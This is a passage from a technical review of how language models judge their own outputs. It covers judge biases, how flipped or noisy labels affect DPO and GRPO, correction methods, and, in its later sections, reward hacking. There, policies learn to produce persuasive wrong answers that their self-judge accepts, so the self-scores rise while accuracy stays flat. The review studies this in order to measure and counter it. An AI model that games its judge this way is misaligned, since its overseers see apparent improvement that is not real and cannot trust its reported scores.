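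The usual remedy for the order effect is to judge each pair in both orders. The TrustJudge method of Wang and colleagues adds up each response's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge gives response X a 0.7 probability of being better when X comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. X then wins with a total of 1.1, against 0.9 for the other response. If the judge always gave 0.7 to whichever response came first, both totals would be 1.0 and the order effect would cancel.

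Longer responses tend to get higher scores, so training on those scores favors length. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with the self-rewarding method for three rounds. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its average response became 85% longer. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from longer responses.

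Zhou and colleagues reduced this effect by subtracting a penalty proportional to a response's length from the judge's preference for it. Without the penalty in the final round of their method, responses were about 7% longer and the corrected win rate was 23.4% instead of 24.9%.

The wording of the grading prompt also matters, as it did in the original self-rewarding experiments. Yagubyan compared two prompts that meant the same thing, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each majority came from only 20 trials and some of the pairs were close. Zhou and colleagues averaged the judge's preferences over two wordings and both response orders. Going back to a single prompt in the last round lowered their corrected win rate by about one point.

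When a prompt asks for several sub-scores at once, the judge's general impression of a response can affect all of them. Sunkavalli measured the correlation between errors in an essay's five sub-scores and found that asking for each sub-score in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Human raters showed the same tendency, and on a matched set of essays no model showed it more strongly than the more affected of two human raters. The judge's verdicts can also change depending on whether the prompt shows it a candidate answer before it has solved the problem.

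### Do models favour their own text?

Several studies have reported that models prefer their own responses to those of other models. This preference isn't necessarily an error, since a model's own response may be better. Later studies therefore counted only comparisons in which the judge's own response was worse, and the judges still often chose it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) objects that this count lacks a control. A model that answered a question wrongly is probably a poor judge of other answers to the same question, so it might vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

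They tested this by replacing the author of the worse response. For each question, they looked for other models' responses that had also lost to the same reference response. The judge then compared one of these with the reference, as it had done with its own. They define self-preference as the difference:

self-preference = probability of voting for its own worse response − probability of voting for another model's worse response.

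The table gives four results, two from MATH-500 and two from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

| Judge | Benchmark | Vote for own wrong answer | Left after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 43.2% | +0.9 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

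Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own text.

The objection holds for much of the earlier evidence, but models differ widely, and negative results for some judges offset positive ones for others in the average. Larger models tend to keep more of the effect. Qwen2.5 72B keeps more than a third of its measured self-preference on MATH-500, but this estimate is imprecise because the model answered only 20 of those problems wrongly. On open-ended tasks, other models decided which response was worse. Having the judge reason before voting did not reliably reduce self-preference, and increased it in several Qwen models.

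When a policy scores its own responses, poor judgment on questions it can't answer is a more worrying source of error than a preference for its own text. A uniform preference raises the scores of all the policy's candidate responses, so it mostly cancels when they are compared with each other. It matters when the comparison includes other text, such as a human answer or a response from an earlier version of the model. Poor judgment on questions the policy can't answer doesn't cancel in this way, and it makes the scores least reliable on the problems where the policy most needs correction.

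### A model's verdict can contradict its own probabilities

After DPO, developers can use a model to rank responses in two ways. They can prompt it for a verdict, or they can compute the reward implied by its probabilities, β · log[π(y)/ref(y)], which is higher for the response whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. If the model had learned one stable standard of quality, the two rankings would usually agree.

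Zhou and colleagues compared them in Mistral-7B over three rounds of self-rewarding. The two disagreed on 48.3 to 50.0% of the pairs from the round just completed and on 49.5 to 52.5% of new pairs, about the 50% expected by chance.

They suggest that the labels from earlier rounds were wrong, that the model's judging had not improved, or both. Their accuracy figures support a simpler explanation, that the prompted judge was guessing. It was right only about 50% of the time on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known labels. A guessing judge will disagree with any other independent judge on half of the pairs, however good the other is.

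Their remedy, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, trains the two rankings to agree. For each pair of responses, a training step does the following:

1. It computes two probabilities that the first response is better, one implied by the policy's probabilities and one from the judging prompts.
2. If one ranking gives either response a probability above 0.7, a consistency loss pulls the other ranking toward it. A second term rewards confident predictions, because the two could otherwise agree by giving 0.5 to everything.
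3. If both rankings favour the same response, DPO trains on the pair with that response as the chosen one. Otherwise the pair contributes nothing to the DPO loss.

After three rounds of training with the new method, Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. The ordinary self-rewarding recipe ended at 10.7%, and training with an outside reward model reached 15.9%. The new method barely changed accuracy on GSM8K. In the final round, leaving out the consistency loss lowered the win rate to 22.7%, and training on all pairs instead of only agreed ones lowered it to 22.4%. Both results were still above the previous round's 18.5%.

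Agreement is useful evidence only if the two rankings make different mistakes. Suppose one is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, with independent errors. Both are right on 42% of pairs and both wrong on 12%, so the label is correct on 78% of the pairs where they agree. If the two always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and their agreement would add no information. On RewardBench, labels were more accurate on pairs where both rankings agreed than the labels either ranking gave by itself.

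On Mistral-7B-Instruct, training the rankings to agree made the labels they agreed on more accurate from round to round, whereas the accuracy fell with the ordinary recipe. This suggests that the training did not remove this benefit there, although it could do so by making the rankings' errors alike. But both rankings come from the same parameters, so a mistake they already share passes through the filter and becomes a training label.

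### A judge tuned on a few examples can fail on others

Developers often adjust a judge's prompt until its scores match a small set of human labels. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes doing this for a judge of code quality. The judge's score exactly matched the reference label for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but for 51.9% of the full set of 54.

The full set of 54 directories includes the 15 tuning examples. The percentages correspond to 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54. If the same 12 still matched, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%.

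Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of directories were also labeled differently. Senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, while a strong model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers' scores labeled the other 39.

Some of the judge's errors were clearly biased in one direction. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that repeatedly allocated memory without releasing it, which would eventually make the program crash. The judge praised the program's conventional style, but a human expert gave it 1. Four attempts to fix such errors by rewriting the rubric or adding checks did not raise agreement above its starting level of 46.3%. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories. Testing the final prompt on human-labelled examples not used in the tuning would have given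 a fairer estimate.

### How much do base models already know about quality?

Training can also teach a model to score itself more accurately, and it may need few examples. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but had no later training to follow instructions. They had it answer open-ended prompts and predict the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 would give its responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They measure the accuracy of these predictions with

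calibration = (1 − average absolute error / 9)².

A perfect prediction scores 1. "Calibration" here means closeness to another model's scores. The word more often means that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time.

With only a few examples in its prompt, the base model had a calibration of 0.632 on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, which corresponds to an error of about 1.8 points per score. The researchers then alternated two kinds of training. In the first, GRPO rewarded the model for good responses and accurate score predictions, both judged by GPT-5.4. In the second, they replaced the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's scores and trained it only on those score tokens, so this step didn't directly train the response. After 15 cycles over the same 160 prompts, calibration reached 0.731, or an error of about 1.3 points. GRPO alone reached 0.675 with about 5,000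 prompts.

Calibration also improved when measured against judges not used in training. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.585 to 0.670 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.651 to 0.709 against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But no humans scored the responses, so it's unclear whether the model got better at judging quality or at imitating preferences that the judge models share.

The calibration figure is also weak evidence that the model can rank its own candidate responses. Suppose an outside judge's scores are spread evenly over 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A model that always predicts 5 is off by 1.2 points on average and gets a calibration of about 0.75, although it can't tell any two responses apart. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing training examples from across the whole range of scores. After this training, the model also predicted very high and very low scores well, unlike the base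 model. GPT-5.4 supplied the scores throughout, so the method makes self-evaluation more accurate by adding information from outside the model.

### Which errors are random and which are systematic?

| Source of error | Type | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of verdicts | Random | Averaging several verdicts |
| Overall severity | Systematic | Comparing candidates within a group, or a human-scored sample |
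| Coarse or clustered scores | Systematic | Probability-weighted scores |
| Response order and prompt wording | Systematic if fixed, random if varied | Averaging over orders and wordings |
| Preference for longer responses | Systematic | A length penalty |
| Preference for the model's own text | Systematic | Comparing only the policy's own responses |
| Questions the policy can't answer | Mostly systematic | Information from outside the policy |
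| Verdicts that contradict the model's probabilities | Mixed | Training only on pairs where they agree |
| Tuning on too few examples | Systematic | More labels and a separate test set |

Whether an error is systematic or random depends partly on how developers use the judge. If the judge favours responses in one position, a fixed order produces the same bias every time. Choosing the order at random for each verdict turns that bias into random error, which averaging can reduce. Averaging also helps with coarse scales if the verdicts vary, because the average of many verdicts approaches the probability-weighted score.

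Developers can randomise the order in which the judge reads responses, but they can't do the same with length or misleading style, because these are part of the response itself. Training can also teach the policy to write longer responses or to imitate the style of good code, whereas the policy has no control over the order.

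## What do random scoring errors do to a policy update?

Averaging several verdicts on a response reduces the random error before training begins. Training also averages out some of the error, because it adds up small updates from many responses, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. How much they cancel depends on the training method. The calculations below start from the simplest case, in which the judge errs at a fixed rate regardless of the prompt or response.

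### Flipped labels in DPO

Suppose A and B are two responses to a prompt and A is truly better. With A as the chosen response, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss is the margin

h = β · log[π(A)/ref(A)] − β · log[π(B)/ref(B)],

which grows from zero as the policy shifts probability from B to A. Let the self-judge pick the wrong response with probability e. When the label is right, DPO pushes the policy toward A with weight 1 − σ(h). When the label is wrong, DPO pushes toward B with weight σ(h). The average push toward A is

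(1 − e) · (1 − σ(h)) − e · σ(h) = 1 − e − σ(h).

| Margin h | Push with correct labels | Push with 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

With correct labels, the push shrinks as the margin h grows but never reaches zero. With a fifth of the labels flipped (e = 0.2), the push is at first 60% as strong as with correct labels. It is about a quarter as strong at h = 1, and it stops at h = log[(1 − e)/e] = 1.39. By then the policy clearly favours A, so a wrong label gets a weight of 0.8 and a right one 0.2, and four right labels exactly balance one wrong label. At e = 0.5 there is no push, and above that the policy learns to prefer the worse response.

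Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove a more general version. If people would prefer A with probability P, the policy that minimises the DPO loss on flipped labels prefers A with probability P + (1 − 2P) · e. They conclude that DPO does not tolerate noise. That is true of the probabilities, but the order of the two responses survives as long as e is below one half. A margin of 1.39 isn't small either. With β = 0.1, it means that the policy's odds of writing A rather than B are about a million times the reference model's odds. So when the averaging works, the main cost is speed. (A soft label of 0.8 would give the same average push without the randomness.)

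A single flip rate for all pairs is unrealistic, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues. A judge with random scoring errors misranks close pairs more often. In the earlier example, it misranked 10% of pairs with a true quality gap of 0.9 and 44% of pairs with a gap of 0.1. The margins would settle at 2.20 and 0.24, so the policy would have only a weak preference between nearly equal responses, which does little harm. But when the judge misranks a pair more than half the time, the policy learns the wrong order. The loss proposed in *When Human Preferences Flip* reverses the update on such pairs, though it requires an estimate of which pairs they are.

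If developers know e, they can cancel the average effect of the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the loss

corrected loss = [(1 − e) · loss(as labelled) − e · loss(reversed)] / (1 − 2e).

The correction adds e/(1 − 2e) to the weight of every pair, which brings the average push back to 1 − σ(h), as with correct labels. At the start, with e = 0.2, every pair, including the wrongly labelled ones, has a weight of 0.83 instead of 0.5. The average comes out right because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, but the individual updates are noisier. Under assumptions about the policy and the data, Chowdhury and colleagues show that the corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs for the same guarantee, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

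The researchers tested the corrected loss by training GPT-2 Large, a small older model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them at random. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, against 0.99 for the corrected loss and 0.99 for DPO on clean labels. The result fits the theory, but random errors are easy to average out in this task because the true preferences nearly all favor the same quality, positive sentiment. The run was also short, at about 1.6 passes through 10,000 pairs, and the researchers knew the flip rate because they had set it.

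### When each pair has only one label

The formula 1 − e − σ(h) describes a pair that receives many independent labels. In practice, the judge usually labels a pair once, and DPO may then train on it several times with the same label, so a wrong label stays wrong on every pass.

Flips can still cancel across pairs if the pairs have enough in common. Suppose the more polite response is the better one in all 1,000 pairs, and the judge has mislabelled 200 of them. If the policy learns a general preference for politeness, 800 pairs strengthen that preference and 200 weaken it. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a version of this for DPO and related losses. If the two kinds of example form well-separated clusters in the network's internal representation and there are enough of them, the error on new pairs stays near zero until the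 flip rate approaches one half. With poorly separated data or very high noise, the number of pairs needed rises steeply. The proof covers only training that stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

With longer training, a large network can also learn each pair separately. The updates for a wrongly labelled pair then push only toward the worse response, and they weaken only as the policy comes to prefer it. The policy ends with 800 right preferences and 200 wrong ones, and the margins of both keep growing. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains why the penalty for leaving the reference model doesn't prevent this. Having only one label per pair makes the preference look certain, which implies an infinite reward gap that outweighs a penalty of any strength. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) gives the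 same explanation for DPO's tendency to overfit.

DPO gives more weight to pairs that contradict what the policy has learnt, and many of these are mislabelled, so the weighting encourages such memorising. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that a policy which has overfitted wrong labels is prone to strong updates on ambiguous pairs. The corrected loss doesn't help here, because its extra weight never fades. If a pair's only label is wrong, the loss keeps pushing the policy in the wrong direction even after the policy has memorised that label. Asking the judge to label a pair again each time it comes up would restore the averaging, but would require more judging.

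These problems may explain why DPO often does worse with noise than the simple formula suggests. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in the noise rate may lower DPO's win rate by 30%.

### The gap between right and wrong responses in GRPO

GRPO is less open to memorising, because it normally samples new responses and collects new verdicts at every step. Its weakness is the strength of the signal. Let a be the policy's accuracy on a prompt. The judge accepts a share

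q = a · true-positive rate + (1 − a) · false-positive rate

of the responses. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is s = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, correct responses have an average advantage of (true-positive rate − q)/s, and wrong ones have (false-positive rate − q)/s. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

advantage gap = J / s.

The table works this out for a policy with 40% accuracy.

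| | Perfect judge | True-positive rate 0.8, false-positive rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination J | 1 | 0.3 |
| Share of responses accepted | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Standard deviation of rewards | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average advantage, correct responses | +1.22 | +0.37 |
| Average advantage, wrong responses | −0.82 | −0.25 |
| Advantage gap | 2.04 | 0.62 |

The faulty judge still favours correct responses, but by less than a third as much. The advantages are just as large, because GRPO scales them to a standard deviation of 1. All of their variance comes from the difference between right and wrong responses when the judge is perfect, but only 9% does with the faulty judge (the square of 0.62/2.04), and the rest is chance. Estimating the direction of the update equally well would take roughly eleven times as many responses. If a judge flips right and wrong verdicts equally often, J is 1 − 2e, the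 same factor that reduces DPO's first push.

Symmetric flips weaken the learning signal in GRPO as well as adding variance. At 40% accuracy, 10% flips reduce the average advantage gap between correct and incorrect answers from 2.04 to 1.62, a loss of about a fifth. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the average reward gap. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) concludes instead that the flips have no first-order effect and add only variance, on the grounds that on average they only shrink the reward and shift it by a constant, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes. The paper's experiment, with a model of about 1B parameters on GSM8K, couldn't have detected a loss of a fifth. Its two runs with 10% flips achieved 0.91 and 1.06 times the result with exact rewards.

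### Does noise change only the speed of learning?

Rad and colleagues turned the advantage gap into a model of a whole training run. They treat each prompt as a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and receives a reward. Here the options are a few recurring ways of solving the problem, some right and some wrong. Let p be the total probability of the wrong ones. With one right and one wrong option, p changes at the rate

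−η · (J / s) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. The last factor is largest when the policy is right half the time and vanishes when it always or never succeeds, so a prompt that the policy never solves teaches it nothing. Every factor except J is positive, and the sign of J therefore decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over.

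Rad and colleagues conclude that any judge with J above zero should eventually bring the policy to the same accuracy as a perfect judge would, and that noise affects only how fast the policy learns. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming problems, with groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. A test suite determined whether each program was correct, and they then flipped outcomes at random. The policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the average of five runs after 1,410 steps.

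| J | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The experiment clearly shows the reversal at J = 0, but Rad and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only weak evidence for equal final accuracy, because the noisy runs ended lower and the experiment stopped too early to show whether they would have caught up. The fall at J = −0.1 is also larger than such a small negative value would suggest. Their likely explanation is that the failing policy wrote longer responses, which ran past the length limit and automatically scored zero, lowering J further.

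The two judges with J = 0.3 gave different results. Rad and colleagues relate this to their finding that errors die out faster late in training if the judge never rejects a correct response, but that judge did worse. The standard deviation, s, explains the difference better. At 12.8% accuracy, a judge that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives many undeserved rewards, which raises s and shrinks the gap. For groups of eight, the expected gap is about 0.60 for this judge and 0.75 for the one that never accepts a wrong answer. Accepting wrong answers therefore shrinks the gap more than rejecting right ones on hard prompts, but the order reverses when most responses are correct.

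A KL penalty changes the conclusion about final accuracy, because a weaker reward signal loses ground to the penalty. Rad and colleagues show that training settles at a point that depends on J. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that this point is always worse with noise than without. In their model, training ends where

odds of a correct answer = reference odds × e^(gap/β).

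The loss in accuracy depends heavily on β. With a reference accuracy of 40% and a very strong penalty of β = 0.5, the judge with rates of 0.8 and 0.5 brings accuracy to about 72%, whereas a perfect judge would bring it to nearly 100%. With β = 0.04, the value used for DeepSeekMath, both judges bring it to nearly 100%. The formula assumes that each round optimises the objective completely, which real training does not do. If noisy runs with a weak penalty end at a lower accuracy, the limited number of training steps is therefore the more likely cause.

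### Correcting for known error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues also calculated the factor by which noise shrinks the GRPO update. It is J · s(clean)/s(noisy), where s(clean) and s(noisy) are the standard deviations of the true and noisy rewards. In the example with 40% accuracy, the factor is 0.30, the ratio of 0.62 to 2.04. For Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the factor is J.

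Their correction replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J.

If the judge accepts correct responses at a rate of 0.8 and wrong ones at a rate of 0.5, the corrected reward is +1.67 for an accepted response and −1.67 for a rejected one. A correct response then averages 0.8 · 1.67 − 0.2 · 1.67 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as with a perfect judge. Ordinary GRPO would cancel this correction when it normalises the rewards, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its noise-free value.

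They first flipped correct rewards at random, with a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a true-positive rate of 0.6, so that J was 0.3 for every model. The table gives the accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Policy | Benchmark | Correct rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
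| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction helped every model, but it usually recovered less than half of the points lost to noise. At the same J, one model lost 0.2 points and another lost 27, so J doesn't predict how many points a model will lose. With lighter noise, Llama 3.2 1B trained with the correction reached 71.0%, well above its result with correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Variation between runs could also explain this result.

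With real reward models as judges, the largest gain from the correction was 6.7 points. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on verdicts from AceMath-7B-RM, scored 59.2% on GSM8K with the correction and 52.5% without it. The other gains on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO were between 2 and 5 points. On programming problems, where the judge accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction raised one policy's score by 1.5 points and the other's by 0.1.

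The correction cannot identify which verdicts are wrong. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the same false-positive rate from every score has no effect, because subtracting the group mean already removes it. The correction therefore only divides every advantage by the same J. A larger learning rate together with a weaker KL penalty gives exactly the same update, so tuning these two settings could produce the same gains without estimating the error rates.

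Estimating the rates is difficult. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,500, for which they had correct solutions. They made half of the solutions wrong, for example by changing numbers, and counted the judge's mistakes. By their bound, the resulting estimate of J could be off by about 0.11, or roughly a fifth of its value. A developer who relies on self-evaluation because they have no answer key would first have to obtain solutions labeled as correct or incorrect.

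A solution with an altered number may also be easier to reject than a mistake that the policy makes itself. The results give some reason for concern, because without the correction both policies learnt more from the other mathematics judge, with an estimated J of 0.46, than from AceMath-7B-RM, with an estimated J of 0.59.

### Where experiments agree and conflict

In most experiments with purely random flips, policies could learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. At 50% flips, where J is zero, it didn't learn.

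Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) found similar tolerance of scoring errors when they trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. In their main experiment, they inverted the rewards of a whole group with a given probability. The final score stayed within one point of the score with correct rewards up to a probability of 20%, and within about two points at 30%. It fell sharply from 40% on. These estimates are rough because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

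Inverting the rewards of individual responses did more harm than inverting those of whole groups. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, compared with 0.900 with correct rewards. The difference makes sense late in training, when the policy solves most problems. If all eight responses in a group are correct, inverting the whole group leaves every advantage at zero. Individual flips at 10% change at least one of the eight rewards 57% of the time, and if only one is changed, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65. Independent verdicts from a self-judge resemble individual flips, so the better results for group flips shouldn't be applied to it.

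Some results don't fit the J analysis. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. They attribute part of the large losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO* to the training setup, which had a fixed number of passes, a KL penalty and no ratio clipping. Ratio clipping limits how much one update can change a response's probability, and adding it raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

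Random rewards, for which J is zero, present a conflict in the other direction. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations: ratio clipping may strengthen the model's existing behaviors, the model may have seen the test problems before, or stronger models may improve under almost any reward. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, a gain after training on self-scores is weak evidence that the scores helped unless the study includes a random-reward control.

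Researchers disagree most sharply about whether random flips are a realistic test. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that practical checkers are usually deterministic, so they repeat the same errors from one evaluation to the next. It also argues that many of the "noisy" labels in an influential demonstration of robustness were correct. The paper's own wrong labels came from the model's mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, these labels lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. A correction similar to that of El Mansouri and colleagues failed on these labels even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

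Gupta and Joshi see no contradiction here, because random flips and labels that repeat the model's own errors are different kinds of noise. This distinction seems right, and it makes the studies of random flips less reassuring for self-evaluation, where the judge may share the policy's mistakes. Experiments with model judges are also less reassuring. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test suite with a model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30B judge but 0.704 with a 4B judge. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differ in both the number and the kind of their errors.

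### Two assumptions that a self-judge may break

The formula J/s applies to one prompt at a time, with that prompt's own error rates. Using one J for all prompts assumes that the rates don't vary between prompts or change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. If a self-judge also accepts most wrong answers on hard problems, J can be negative there while the average over all problems looks good. The policy would then improve on problems it can already solve and get worse on the rest. The rates can also change as the policy changes.

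The analysis also assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer to a prompt. In the earlier example, the policy had 40% accuracy, and the judge had a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.5. Suppose this policy gives two wrong answers, X and Y, 30% of the time each, and the judge always accepts X and never accepts Y. The false-positive rate is still 0.5, J is still 0.3, and the average advantage of wrong responses is still −0.25.

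| Answer | Probability | Share accepted | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 0.8 | +0.37 |
| X (wrong) | 30% | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| Y (wrong) | 30% | 0 | −1.28 |

The update now reinforces the wrong answer X twice as strongly as the correct one. Accuracy may still rise at first, because the policy produces Y less often. But once the policy stops producing Y, the judge accepts every remaining wrong answer, and J has fallen from 0.3 to −0.2.

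## What happens when the policy learns which wrong answers its judge accepts?

A judge that is good on average can still reward some wrong answers more than correct ones. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers with probability 0.8, and a tenth of the policy's wrong answers contain a persuasive mistake. The judge accepts those with probability 0.95 and other wrong answers with probability 0.3. Its false-positive rate is then 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.95 = 0.365, so J is 0.8 − 0.365 = 0.435. But if each accepted answer gets a reward of 1, answers with the persuasive mistake average 0.95 and correct answers only 0.8, so the policy with the highest expected reward always makes the mistake.

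How far the policy moves in that direction depends on the KL penalty. The table uses the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's average reward.

| Penalty β | Correct | Persuasive mistake | Other wrong answers | Judge accepts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 6% | 54% | 54% | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 22% | 8% | 79% | 0.02 |
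| 0.1 | 59% | 40% | 1% | 86% | −0.14 |
| 0.04 | 14% | 86% | 0% | 93% | −0.15 |

With a strong penalty, accuracy rises because the policy drops the mistakes that the judge usually catches. Accuracy peaks where J reaches zero. Beyond that point, the remaining wrong answers score higher than the correct ones. The acceptance rate rises all the way down the table, so a developer who saw only the self-scores would see steady improvement. If the judge had accepted every wrong answer with the same probability of 0.365, the policy would be almost always correct at β = 0.04.

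*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias in a judge's scores while the true reward stays flat or falls.

### A model that learns to convince itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether this happens when a model judges its own answers to GSM8K problems. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, and each round had three steps:

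1. The policy samples four responses to each of 128 training problems. It has to return only a final answer and a short trace of its working, with its reasoning mode switched off.
2. The same model scores each response from 0 to 1 without an answer key. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. DPO trains the policy on pairs of responses to the same problem, with an accepted response as the chosen one and a rejected response as the rejected one.

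After two rounds, a program compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 test problems with the answer key, which was not shown to the judge or used in training. The judge–truth gap is the share of responses the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

Averaged over three runs, the acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, so the gap between them grew from about 51 to 73.5 points. In five-round runs, checked on 128 test problems, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy did not change significantly. The judge's J was 0.31 before training, so its average error rates did not predict the growing gap.

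Because the judge shares its parameters with the policy, training could have made the judge more lenient instead of making the responses more persuasive. To separate the two effects, Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to score the wrong answers from before and after training. The frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for an 8B model. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy was making its errors more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were tidy but contained arithmetic errors, and they became shorter on average, which rules out a simple preference for longer answers.

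A control run replaced the self-scores with true correctness and left the rest of the training unchanged. The gap between the judge's scores and true accuracy then changed by less than one point, so DPO by itself does not produce persuasive errors. But accuracy rose by only three points even with correct labels. Because this short training had so little room to improve the policy, the flat accuracy under self-scoring does not show how much the wrong scores harmed learning. The clearer finding is that the self-scores rose substantially while accuracy stayed flat.

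Simonds and colleagues had obtained real gains from self-scores, but on tasks where checking an answer was easier.

### How large can the gap become?

Let a again be the policy's accuracy. Subtracting it from the share of responses that the judge accepts gives

judge–truth gap = (1 − a) · false-positive rate − a · (1 − true-positive rate).

The first term is the share of all responses that the judge wrongly accepts, and the second is the share it wrongly rejects. A false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap is at most 1 − a. The gap can reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

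| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 0.93 |
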